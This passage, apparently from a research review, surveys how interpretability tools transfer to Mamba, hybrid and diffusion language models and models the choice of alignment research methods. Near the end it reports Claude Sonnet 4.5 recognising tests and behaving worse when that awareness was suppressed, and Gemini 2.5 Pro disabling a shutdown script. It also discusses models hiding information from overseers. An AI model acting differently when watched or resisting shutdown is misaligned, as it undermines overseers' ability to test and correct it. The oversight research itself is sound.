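| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

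Patching inside the layer revealed a two-stage process in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, where earlier results had suggested a single step. The convolution in layer 0 moved information about the key to the token after the value, and the recurrence then retrieved it. To patch there, Arora and colleagues loaded the trained weights into a plain PyTorch version of Mamba and checked that it performed the same. They now count this process as induction too, because it has the same two stages, although both take place in one layer.

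The convolution was essential for this task. Mamba failed when it had no convolution or one that covered only the current token, and succeeded once the convolution covered two tokens.

Arora and colleagues then designed a harder task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. They compare it to reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and working out who ate the chicken. Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture, including attention, at every size. Patching between the layers still showed the same contrast in mechanism as before, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

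Mamba could also learn this task without its convolution, reaching 93.4% compared with 92.2% for Based. Patching showed that Mamba without the convolution used two layers for induction, much as a transformer does. So even within Mamba, the mechanism depends on the task and on one small component of the block, the convolution.

### Retrieval in larger pretrained models

These were small models trained on artificial data, so their circuits may differ from those in real language models. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found more similarity between architectures.

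Bick and colleagues looked at MMLU, a multiple-choice test where the model has to name the letter of the right option. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head, which they call the gather head, summarises each option at the end of its line. A head in the next layer, the aggregate head, selects the right summary. When they removed either head from a version of the model without its later layers, accuracy fell from 66% to about 25%, which is no better than guessing.

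Two models without attention also used this mechanism, but less precisely. Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four Mamba channels at the aggregate stage to reach 52%. Llamba-8B is weaker evidence that models with different architectures learn the same mechanism independently, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Its gather and aggregate heads are even in the same two layers as Llama's.

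Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to the difference between toy and pretrained models. The later patching inside Mamba's layers also revealed two stages, so the disagreement now looks smaller.

In the hybrid model Zamba2-7B, attention performs most of the aggregation. Disabling nine attention heads cut MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average score on general-knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. This might suggest that the recurrent layers in a hybrid contribute little to retrieval.

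### How a hybrid decides what to look up

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows that recurrent layers play an important part in answering questions about information in the prompt. The paper studies Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite-4.0-H, which uses Mamba-2 and has attention in only four of its 40 layers. Each prompt contains eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them.

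Their main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B. They cut the model off after each layer in turn, and it began to retrieve answers only once they kept layer 19, an attention layer. They then intervened on groups of three consecutive recurrent layers, either setting the layers' outputs to zero throughout the prompt or replacing the outputs at the last token with those from a prompt that had the same dictionary but a different question.

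| Recurrent layers | Accuracy after removal | Model answers the other prompt's question |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1% | 0% |
| 16–18 | 100% | 99% |

Layers 0–2 are necessary, but in this task they only preserve the identity of each token. Replacing them with a linear map kept task accuracy at 100%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Layers 16–18 determine which entry the model looks up. Replacing their output on a question about ginger with their output on a question about bananas makes the model give the value for bananas. Removing these layers cut layer 19's attention to the correct entry from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers recovered the answer, so someone who had only removed them might have concluded that they don't matter.

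Zeng and colleagues tested whether layers 16–18 affect the query or the keys in layer 19. A query computed without these layers picked out the correct entry on only about half of the prompts, while keys computed without them worked every time. The information about what to look up was already in the recurrent state before the last token. Copying the states of layers 16–18 from the other prompt redirected 99% of answers, but copying only the input to these layers at the last token redirected none.

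An attribution graph with frozen attention would leave out this step, because the recurrent layers affect the answer through the query.

### Transplanting layers between architectures

Zeng and colleagues then moved the same computation between Qwen and Granite. They fitted linear maps to translate one model's activations into the other's, without changing either model's weights. In one test, they inserted the donor's output for a different question. In another, they replaced the receiver's layers with the donor's.

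| Donor and receiver | Donor's output redirects the answer | Accuracy with the layers removed | Accuracy with the donor's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite-1B | 98% | 1% | 92% |
| Granite-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91% | 30% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite-7B | 99% | 0% | 94% |
| Granite-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 83% | 35% | 46% |

The linear maps can't account for most of this. Accuracy was at most 30% with a linear map alone, and at most 28% when the donor's layers were present but their recurrent parts were switched off.

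The last transfer worked poorly. Zeng and colleagues measured it immediately after layer 19 so that later layers couldn't compensate. The intact Qwen model scores 75% at that point. Granite-7B spreads the computation over two groups of recurrent layers separated by an attention layer, which probably makes it harder to transfer.

The circuit also changes with model size. In Qwen3.5 models up to 9B, one group of recurrent layers guides all the main retrieval layers. In the 27B model, no single group can redirect the answer, but transplanting several together redirects 98% of answers. Removing those groups leaves accuracy at 100%. All this evidence comes from short dictionaries, so the circuit could work differently when a model retrieves something from ordinary text.

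### Methods and findings carry over differently

Patching works on these architectures because recording and overwriting an activation means the same thing in all of them. Researchers still have to choose what to overwrite. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting layer 16, 17 or 18 alone never changed the answer, but transplanting all three together nearly always did. Patching one layer at a time, as is common on transformers, would have missed the circuit. Recurrent models also have new places to intervene, such as the convolution, the whole state or a single write to the state, which Young targeted with WriteSAE.

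Findings about particular components transfer less well. A list of induction heads does not apply to Mamba, which has no attention heads, and a hybrid may split a familiar circuit between attention and recurrent layers. The algorithm, such as storing a value with its key and looking it up later, seems to carry over better. A circuit found in one model is therefore a useful hypothesis about another, but researchers have to test it there.

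Some mechanisms may also be too spread out to describe as one small circuit. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reports patching and ablation scores for groups of Mamba activations chosen with SAEs. The groups scored 0.72 for necessity but only 0.58 for sufficiency on their own. The paper concludes that Mamba's computation is distributed rather than modular. But scores from Mamba alone can't show that Mamba is more distributed than a transformer, and the 27B Qwen model also has plenty of redundancy.

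For safety work, the need for a hypothesis is probably a bigger obstacle than the model's architecture. Researchers can easily write two prompts that differ only in a name or a dictionary key, but they would find it much harder to write two that differ only in whether the model is being deceptive, and nobody can write such a pair for a hidden goal they don't yet suspect.

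## Interpretability tools on diffusion language models

Dream and LLaDA are still transformers, so a researcher studying a single pass has the same components to examine as in an autoregressive transformer. The new difficulty is deciding which pass to study, because these models run many passes over the same text.

### Choosing a step and a position

In a left-to-right transformer, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the residual stream at a token stays the same once the model has computed it. A layer and a position are enough to identify an activation. In a diffusion model, attention runs in both directions, and *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) points out that LLaDA reprocesses the full sequence at every step. An activation therefore needs three labels:

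x_{ℓ,k,i}

where ℓ is the layer, k is the denoising step (one pass through the model) and i is the position. A 30-token answer that takes 30 steps has 900 vectors at each layer instead of 30.

Suppose the text so far is "The ___ sat on the ___". The first blank has no word yet, so an active feature there can only represent the surrounding text or the model's prediction for that blank. Once the model fills in "cat", the vector at that position represents a word in the text, and filling in "mat" later can change the vector again. A probe for animals that works on written words may fail on blanks, even though the vectors have the same width and come from the same layer.

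A researcher also has to know the order in which the model writes words to read the vector just before it writes a particular one. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA mostly writes from left to right in practice, with reversals of only a token or two, because the easiest token to predict is usually the one right after the text it already has. Dream's order is more flexible, so a researcher would have to record it for every run.

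*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes several ways researchers have handled the steps when training SAEs on image diffusion models: training a separate SAE for each step, reusing one step's dictionary at the others, or giving a shared dictionary the step number as an extra input. It instead proposes a single code for the whole run, so that each feature follows one thing from step to step. A masked diffusion language model may need less special handling of steps, because the share of masks in the text already shows roughly how far the model has got.

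### How DLM-Scope trained its SAEs

The broadest test of an interpretability tool on text diffusion models is *DLM-Scope*, which Wang and colleagues (not the group that compared Mamba with Pythia in *Towards Universality*) released in February 2026 and presented at ICML. They paired Dream-7B with Qwen-2.5-7B, and LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B. In each model, they trained top-k SAEs on six layers: two shallow, two middle and two deep. Each layer had six SAEs with different numbers of active features. Every SAE had 16K features, and the SAE training budget was 150 million tokens per model.

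The SAEs for the diffusion models were trained on vectors collected by masking a random share of each text and running the model once. One type of SAE was trained only on vectors from masked positions, and the other only on vectors from unmasked positions. Because the masked share varied, each SAE has a single dictionary for all mask rates.

When LLaDA generates text, the remaining masks tend to be at the end, so an SAE trained on text with randomly placed masks may describe the model less well during generation.

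In the splice test, replacing an early layer's activations in Dream or LLaDA with the reconstruction from an SAE with few active features could unexpectedly lower the loss. The model then predicted masked words better than it did from its own activations. The effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen.

A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss doesn't make these SAEs more faithful. On LLaDA, allowing more active features generally moved the change in loss towards zero, which suggests that the improvement comes from what the sparse reconstruction leaves out. The early layers may contain noise that hurts the predictions, but this is a guess. In deeper layers, SAEs with too few active features disturbed the model more. The sizes of these changes are hard to compare with Qwen's, because predicting the next token and filling in blanks are different tasks.

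To find out whether people could understand the features, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe each one and then use the description to predict which text samples would activate it. In their published examples, a feature for the letters "ht" got a perfect score. A feature for single-letter mathematical variables scored 0.714, but only 4 of its 14 samples activated it, so predicting that none would activate it would have scored the same.

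### Steering over thirty steps

The most striking claim in *DLM-Scope* is that SAE features steer diffusion models better than left-to-right ones. The team added a feature's direction to the residual stream and measured the concept gain C, which is how much more strongly the text expressed the feature's concept, and the relative drop in perplexity P, where a negative value means that the text became less fluent. The overall score is

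S = C + 0.3P

The table gives the average results with 80 active features. "Masked" and "unmasked" are the positions from which Dream's SAEs learned.

| Layer | C, Qwen | C, Dream masked | C, Dream unmasked | S, Qwen | S, Dream masked | S, Dream unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
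| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream has the best overall score at every layer except 14, but its concept gains are about the same as Qwen's until the last layer. Its advantage in the early layers comes from fluency. Qwen hardly responds at layer 27, so comparing 0.38 with −0.02 there sets Dream's best layer against Qwen's worst. At each model's best layer, the figures are 0.38 for Dream and 0.15 for Qwen, which is still a large gap.

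Wang and colleagues say that scores in deep layers are typically 2 to 10 times higher for diffusion models. At layer 23, the better Dream score is only 1.6 times Qwen's, and at layer 27 a ratio is meaningless because Qwen's score is negative. The claim fits LLaDA and LLaMA better, since their scores at layer 26 are 0.20 and 0.04.

Even the concept gains may not be directly comparable between Dream and Qwen. On Dream, the team added the direction at every position on each of 30 steps. They describe the steering of Qwen as a single intervention in a left-to-right pass, which leaves it unclear how often they added the direction while Qwen wrote its 30 tokens. The additions to Dream don't accumulate directly, because each pass starts again from the tokens, but every word Dream keeps from a steered pass becomes context for the next. If Dream fills in its most confident positions first, steering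 can also affect where it writes, by raising its confidence in a concept word at whichever blank suits that word best, whereas Qwen always has to write the next token.

Repeating the intervention probably doesn't explain the gap on its own. In one published example, the team steered Dream towards words like "upper" and "lower". With 10 steps, the model used these words repeatedly. With 30 steps it used them once, and with 50 steps it mentioned only an upper limit. The effect weakened as the number of interventions rose. A likely reason is that with 10 steps Dream has to fill in about three of the 30 blanks at once, and it can't base its choice of one word on the others it chooses in the same step. This is only one feature and one prompt, but it shows that the number of steps can change the result.

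It also casts some doubt on the fluency scores. Repetitive text often has low perplexity, and steering Dream at layer 27 with the SAE for unmasked positions lowered perplexity by 18%. The steered text may be more fluent, or only more repetitive.

A fairer comparison would have both models write one token per pass, steer both on every pass, and choose the steering strength on separate prompts. It would also include an ordinary steering vector, because such vectors have sometimes beaten SAE features on transformers. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that an ordinary steering vector works on LLaDA, most strongly in the early denoising steps, but does not transfer reliably to an autoregressive model.

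### What Dream inherits from Qwen

Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and continued training with masks. According to *MDPO* (2025), this diffusion training used 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion already used to train Qwen2.5. Many of Dream's features could therefore come from Qwen, which would make it easier to apply tools built for autoregressive models.

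LLaDA is a better test because its developers trained it from scratch. SAEs worked there too, with the same lower loss in early layers. But LLaDA and LLaMA-3 are less closely matched than Dream and Qwen. *Can You Detect the Difference?* notes that LLaDA has slightly smaller MLPs and uses plain multi-head attention, while LLaMA-3 uses grouped-query attention. But *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the two models have comparable accuracy on 15 standard tasks. The two pairs are good evidence that the SAE recipe works on diffusion models, but neither isolates diffusion's effect on SAE quality.

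A simple experiment could show how much Dream inherited from Qwen. The two models' SAEs have the same size and sit at the same layers, so a researcher could splice Qwen's SAEs into Dream and measure how much they degrade its performance. If they worked nearly as well as Dream's own, the trained SAEs would have survived the move to diffusion, along with the method for training them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Dream also work in its instruction-tuned version. Up to layer 23, they worked almost as well as SAEs trained directly on the tuned model. At layer 27 they raised the loss much more, especially while the model was answering instructions. Steering also scored highest at layer 27, so it would be better to train a new SAE for steering the tuned model there.

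### Features that change while the model writes

Diffusion also lets researchers follow a single position over time. *DLM-Scope* measures the Jaccard similarity between the sets of most active features at a position on consecutive steps, where 1 means the set did not change. The team had Dream answer 800 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, writing one token on each of 128 steps.

Dream's accuracy depended heavily on the order in which it filled in blanks. It solved 8% of the problems in random order, 56% when it started where its top two candidates were furthest apart in probability, and 59% when it started where its full probability distribution was most concentrated. Under the random order, the features changed little from step to step. Under the other two orders, features at the blanks changed more at first and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing after the model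 had chosen the word.

The team suggests that these patterns could help people design better writing orders. Three orders are too few to establish that, especially since the two good ones are similar. The measurement also may not need an SAE, since a researcher could compare the raw vectors between steps.

The continuing change in deep layers matters for monitoring because a probe applied to a word just after the model writes it could give a different score 20 steps later, even though the word is the same. But the strongest feature at each position stayed largely stable under all three orders, so a probe that depends on a dominant feature may not be affected much.

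### Circuits before and after diffusion training

Dream was initialized from Qwen's weights, so researchers can compare circuits in the two models directly. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) did this in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using edge attribution patching, the gradient method that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had adapted to Mamba. They also studied LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, a diffusion model initialized from it.

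Patching compares two prompts, and in a diffusion model the masks could easily differ between them as well as the text. Kong and colleagues therefore kept the masks and the schedule of steps the same in both prompts and changed only the visible text. They then combined the scores over the steps.

They chose two tasks that a model can solve from the preceding text: identifying a name in a short story, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. In the other two, the rest of the sequence matters as well. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target, and in infilling it writes a missing phrase between two pieces of text. To check this division, they measured how much the later text reduces a diffusion model's uncertainty about a token:

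ΔH = H(x_t | earlier text) − H(x_t | all other text)

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction. ΔH was positive for Countdown and infilling but not for the other two tasks.

For each model they kept the 1,000 connections with the highest scores. The table shows the overlap between the two sets (again as Jaccard similarity) and the average layer of the important components, weighted by their scores.

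| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Overlap, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training keeps more of the old circuits for tasks that depend on the preceding text, and reorganises the circuits for other tasks towards early layers. The change in depth supports this conclusion, because it is much larger for Countdown and infilling in both pairs. The overlap is less convincing, because Dream shares more connections with Qwen on infilling than on names, and an overlap of 0.193 means that only about 324 of the 1,000 connections are the same.

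Ablation gives some support to the claim about names. Removing the shared connections cut Dream's accuracy to 28.1%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared ones left it at 92.4%. But the shared connections might have had higher scores, so removing unshared connections with equally high scores would be a better control.

The study also can't show how much of the change comes from diffusion itself. Dream was trained on new data as well as with a new objective, and another 580 billion tokens of ordinary training might also have altered Qwen's circuits. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect.

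They also applied the logit lens to individual attention heads and MLPs. In Qwen and LLaMA-2, a few components pointed strongly to the relevant names or digits, while in the diffusion models the evidence was spread over more components. If that holds more widely, looking for one decisive head will be less productive in diffusion models. But the logit lens shows only how a component's output aligns with the vocabulary. A component in Dream could be just as specialised but write its result in a form that later layers have to decode.

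### Attribution graphs for image diffusion

Kong and colleagues combined all the steps, so their circuits don't show whether a model computes differently at the start and end of a run. Research on image models suggests it might. In *DifFRACT* (June 2026), Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov built transcoders and attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, which turns noise into a picture in four steps. In the layers they studied, the model keeps separate residual streams for the prompt and the image, which exchange information through attention.

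They trained one transcoder for each of 16 layers in each stream and adjusted its input according to the step t:

x′ = x ∘ (1 + a(t)) + b(t)

where a(t) and b(t) are learned vectors and ∘ is entrywise multiplication. The same features can then serve all the steps even though the typical activations change. Without this adjustment, transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

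Each graph explains one feature at one step, not a whole image. Other features accounted for 84% of the value to be explained for features in the text stream, but only 46% for features in the image stream. In the image stream, error terms made up another 30%, the raw inputs 12%, and the rest was lost when the team simplified the graph. The team also checked 30 graphs by comparing the predicted influences with the effects of ablation in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on how much computation they allowed.

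The text stream's share of the attribution in the graphs fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. To test this, the team suppressed the features for "cat" in the text stream. This removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done during the first two steps, but from none of 36 when done during the last two. A researcher who had looked only at the final step would have missed the features that put the cat in the pictures.

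Another test used objects with a usual colour, such as a stop sign that comes out red when the prompt asks for white. Suppressing a red feature and three features chosen from its graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of pictures, compared with 36.2% without intervention. Choosing the three features by how often they were active alongside the red one gave 76.7%, which is not significantly worse. Using the graph had a clearer advantage in preserving the object, which was ruined in 13.8% of pictures, compared with 21.7% when the features were chosen by how often they were active together.

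These tests are stronger than many earlier ones because human annotators judged the pictures without knowing which intervention the team had used. But the cases are not a random sample, because the team found them by browsing about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs.

Results were weaker on another model, SD3.5-medium. The share of attribution from the image stream rose only to 63.9% by the last step, compared with 94.6% on FLUX.1 schnell. Interventions chosen from graphs corrected the colour in 65.7% of the cases where the model had shown the bias, and ruined the object in 33.3%. They still did better than interventions chosen by joint activity, which corrected 41.4% and ruined 57.6%, but a vision-language model evaluated these pictures rather than human raters. SD3.5-medium also had the least faithful graphs of the three models tested.

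### From one pass to the next

An image model passes its whole grid of numbers to the next step, so a researcher could use gradients to trace how a feature at one step affects a feature at the next. *DifFRACT* works only within single steps, however. Tracing across steps is harder with text. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) explains that LLaDA keeps only a sequence with a token or a mask at each position between steps, so the activations don't carry over.

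If z_k is this sequence at step k, one step amounts to

p_k = model(z_k)

z_{k+1} = choose(z_k, p_k)

where p_k holds the predicted probabilities and "choose" decides which positions to fill and with which words. Gradients can't pass through that choice. Suppose the model always takes the more likely of two words. Raising the probability of "guilty" from 0.30 to 0.45 then changes nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the word and perhaps everything the model writes afterwards.

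An attribution graph for a word the model fills in at step 20 would end at the tokens already in the text. If an important token appeared at step 12, the researcher would have to draw a second graph for that step and join the two at that token. The second graph would explain why the model preferred that token, but not why it filled in that position before the others. If the order depends on confidence, the researcher would also have to compare the model's confidence at several positions, which ordinary attribution graphs don't do.

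*DifFRACT* reports a median of 40 minutes on an H100 chip per graph. At that rate, graphs for one feature at each of 128 steps would take about 85 hours, though graphs for a short text should take less time because it has fewer positions than an image.

Researchers also need to interpret interventions carefully. If a researcher changes a feature at step 3 and the final answer changes, the feature may have affected the answer directly, or it may have changed one early word that then influenced all the others. Rerunning the model with the original words forced into place would separate the two effects.

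The break between steps helps oversight because LLaDA carries information from one step to the next only in the partly written text, which people can read, whereas a recurrent state can hold information that never appears in the output. A diffusion model could still hide a message in its choice of words. Future designs may also remove this advantage. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds new modules to LLaDA and Dream and trains them over consecutive passes, which suggests that some diffusion models could carry hidden information between steps.

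### Tools still waiting for a test on text

Transcoders and attribution graphs have worked on image diffusion models, but apparently no one has published a version for a text diffusion model. Dream would be a good first model to try because its MLPs have the same form as Qwen's. A researcher could first try transcoders from Qwen2.5-7B, then train new ones on masked and unmasked positions and compare the errors. If the errors depended strongly on the share of masked positions, that would be a reason to adjust the transcoders for each denoising step, as *DifFRACT* does.

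The tuned lens also appears to be untested on diffusion language models. It should be possible to train one in the usual way, since every pass ends in a prediction that the lens can learn to match. The lens might need different corrections for blanks and written words, because the model has to build up a guess at each blank but already has the written words in its input.

Published tests of probes on text diffusion models are hard to find, which is surprising because probes need the least access, though some studies may well exist. A deception probe would be the most useful for safety. A researcher could repeat the "Alice" and "Bob" experiment on LLaDA, train probes at several steps and see how early they identify the correct answer when the model is about to give a false one. The whole reply is blank at the first step, so a probe that worked at that step could alert an overseer before the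 model writes anything.

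## Choosing alignment research methods when the architecture may change

Researchers have to choose projects before anyone has tested every tool on every design. The choice is hardest when one method is more useful on today's transformers and another is more likely to keep working on whatever replaces them. A simple expected-value model can at least show what the choice depends on.

### A model of the choice

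Let V be a method's value for safety on transformers, p the probability that the systems that matter use a different design, and s the share of the method's value that survives the change. The method is worth V if the architecture stays the same and sV if it changes, so its expected value is

(1 − p)V + p·sV = V(1 − p + ps)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Method A is simple and portable, with V = 1 and s = 0.9. Method B explains more but depends heavily on the transformer, with V = 1.5 and s = 0.3. At p = 0.4, their expected values are

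A: 1 × (0.6 + 0.36) = 0.96

B: 1.5 × (0.6 + 0.12) = 1.08

Method B is the better choice, even though it would lose most of its value if the architecture changed. Method A becomes better only if the probability of a change, p, is above about 0.53.

The break-even point depends strongly on how much better B is today:

| B's value on transformers (A's is 1) | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 |
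| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 |

If B is worth three times as much as A, B is the better choice unless a change is certain. Forecasts about architecture therefore matter most when two methods are about equally useful now. V is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because researchers have hardly tested how much interpretability improves safety.

The value of p depends on what the method is for. A team building a monitor for a model that its company will release next month knows the architecture, so p is either 0 or 1. A team preparing for the AI systems of 2030 has to guess p. Outsiders can't be sure of it even for today's leading closed models.

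A funder can also support both methods. Splitting the money evenly between A and B has an expected value of 1.02 at p = 0.4, which is lower than that of spending it all on B. But if the architecture changes, the split is worth 0.675 and B alone is worth 0.45. The split makes sense if having almost no working tools would be much worse than having mediocre ones, or if additional funding for B would soon have diminishing returns. Barez and colleagues recommend spreading investment more widely, across interpretability, behavioural evaluation, monitoring and governance. They also advise investors to estimate how much the same resources would improve safety elsewhere before spending heavily on interpretability.

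### Refitting costs and a gradual change

The model so far assumes that moving a method to a new design is free. Let c be the cost of refitting it, in the same units as V. If refitting would cost more than it is worth, researchers can abandon the method, so the expected value becomes

(1 − p)V + p·max(sV − c, 0)

Suppose refitting reduces the value of A by 0.05 and the value of B by 0.3. At p = 0.4, A is then worth 0.94 and B 0.96, and the break-even value of p falls from 0.53 to 0.42. A larger reduction for B could lower it only to 0.37, because once the reduction was large enough, researchers would give up on B after a change instead of refitting it.

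c should include only the extra work that a new architecture requires, since every new model needs a new probe or dictionary anyway. For a transcoder on the MLPs of a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, c may be close to zero. For an attribution graph, c includes deriving the rules for the recurrent layers, writing the software and checking that the graphs are faithful.

The timing of this work also matters. If researchers adapt B before they know whether the architecture will change, they spend 0.3 in effort for certain. If they wait, they spend it only if the change happens, so at p = 0.4 the expected effort is 0.12. Waiting is therefore better, unless the adaptation takes so long that people use the new systems for months without a working tool.

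A gradual move through hybrids changes the calculation because hybrids keep some attention layers and usually their MLPs. Let q be the probability that the systems that matter are hybrids, and r the probability that they have no attention at all. With separate survival shares s_h and s_r for the two cases, and leaving refitting costs aside, the expected value is

V(1 − q − r + q·s_h + r·s_r)

Suppose the total probability of a change is 0.6 and A keeps 0.9 of its value after any change, so A is worth 0.94. If B keeps only 0.3 of its value after any change, B is worth 0.87 and A is the better choice. But if most of the probability is on hybrids (q = 0.5, r = 0.1), and B keeps 0.7 of its value on a hybrid and 0.3 after any other change, B is worth 1.17. B is then the better choice, even though it depends more on transformers and the total probability of a change is still 0.6.

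Hybrids also give researchers time to learn how to handle recurrent layers before attention disappears, if it ever does. But researchers may have to refit the same tool several times during a gradual change, because the recurrent layers keep changing. In this example, B is worth 1.05 on a hybrid, and three refits at 0.3 each would use up 0.9 of that.

The share of tools that survive on hybrids may also be smaller than it appears. A tool that explains only the attention layers could produce a convincing account and still miss how the recurrent layers determine what the model retrieves.

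### Should methods work on every architecture?

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the field may need approaches that work across architectures. Barez and colleagues see a promising direction in finding out which parts of interpretability depend on the architecture and which reflect general principles of neural computation, but they don't say that every method has to be general.

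Some alignment researchers want tools that carry over to new architectures without much new investment each time, along with a guarantee that no dangerous computation bypasses the structures the tools read. One proposed route is to prove that training tends to produce certain internal structures whatever the architecture. A tool that met both requirements would have s close to 1, but nobody has built one, so its present value is close to zero.

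Others put present usefulness first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that his team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead tests its methods on concrete tasks in current models. (He is also one of the many authors of *Open Problems*, so these positions don't belong to two separate camps.)

The DeepMind team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, illustrates the approach with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector might have caused some of that behaviour by itself, which the DeepMind team considers unlikely but worth checking. The best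 vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better.

In this case, the useful method was also portable, because steering vectors depend very little on the architecture. The essay's general advice is to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to try more complex ones only when those fail. In another example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. They read the model's reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The investigation required no access to activations, so it would have worked just as well on a hybrid.

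Researchers who follow the pragmatic advice will mostly start with methods that should also survive a change of architecture. One exception is reading the model's reasoning, which works only as long as models reason in text. The DeepMind team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that might reason in vectors instead, but thinks the problem is hard to study productively now because nobody knows what those models will look like. Apart from this case, the pragmatic advice conflicts with preparing for a new architecture only for more demanding methods, such as attribution graphs.

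The team reasons similarly about the future of AI in general. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives soon, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look "similar-ish" to current language models. Even if a major change comes later, the team considers trying hard to understand the best current models a fairly robust strategy. It adds that predicting what will transfer is hard anyway, and that someone who expects a completely different kind of AI should be less excited about nearly all empirical safety research.

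This is a good answer to the worry that future AI will not be a language model, but a weaker answer to the worry about hybrid architectures. Qwen3.5 is similar to earlier language models, yet attribution graphs need new rules to work on it. A researcher can therefore doubt that AI will change beyond recognition and still think that a tool that depends on attention will probably need to be reworked.

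*Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025) is an interview with a co-author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety. It covers assumptions behind the company's safety work, including "current paradigm continuation". A move from transformers to hybrids would probably fit this assumption, but it would still break some interpretability tools.

The first commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that choosing projects by expected impact steers researchers away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The objection also applies to the model above, because nobody can estimate V for a discovery that no one has imagined. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small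 improvements. According to the essay, undirected research may produce the most important insights, but researchers are likely to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

### Ideas that outlast their tools

Research on one architecture might also teach something useful even if the tools don't survive. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends a version of this view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as his personal opinion. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. He argues that researchers who understand why an alignment method works have a better chance of noticing when a new design is about to break it.

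Gao's own research method may be valuable even if it doesn't carry over to other architectures. His team trains small, sparse models from scratch so that their circuits are easier to understand. A 2022 study of how a transformer identifies names found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He says approaches like this can't scale to the most capable models, but hopes fully understanding a small model would teach researchers how to understand a larger one. A critic in the comments considers full understanding unattainable, but still thinks many of these research directions are more likely to generalise to very different AI systems.

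Some evidence suggests that ideas outlast tools. Potts writes that the discovery of induction heads in transformers led to better state-space models, such as H3 and Based. The idea also helped researchers find related mechanisms in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

We could add this to the model as a bonus K that doesn't depend on the architecture:

V(1 − p + ps) + K

If B has a bonus of 0.2 and A has none, the break-even point in the original example rises from 0.53 to 0.74. But almost anyone can claim such a bonus for their own research. People remember induction heads because the idea turned out to be useful, and tend to forget findings that didn't. In Potts's example, the discovery also helped people build better models, which is different from helping them oversee those models.

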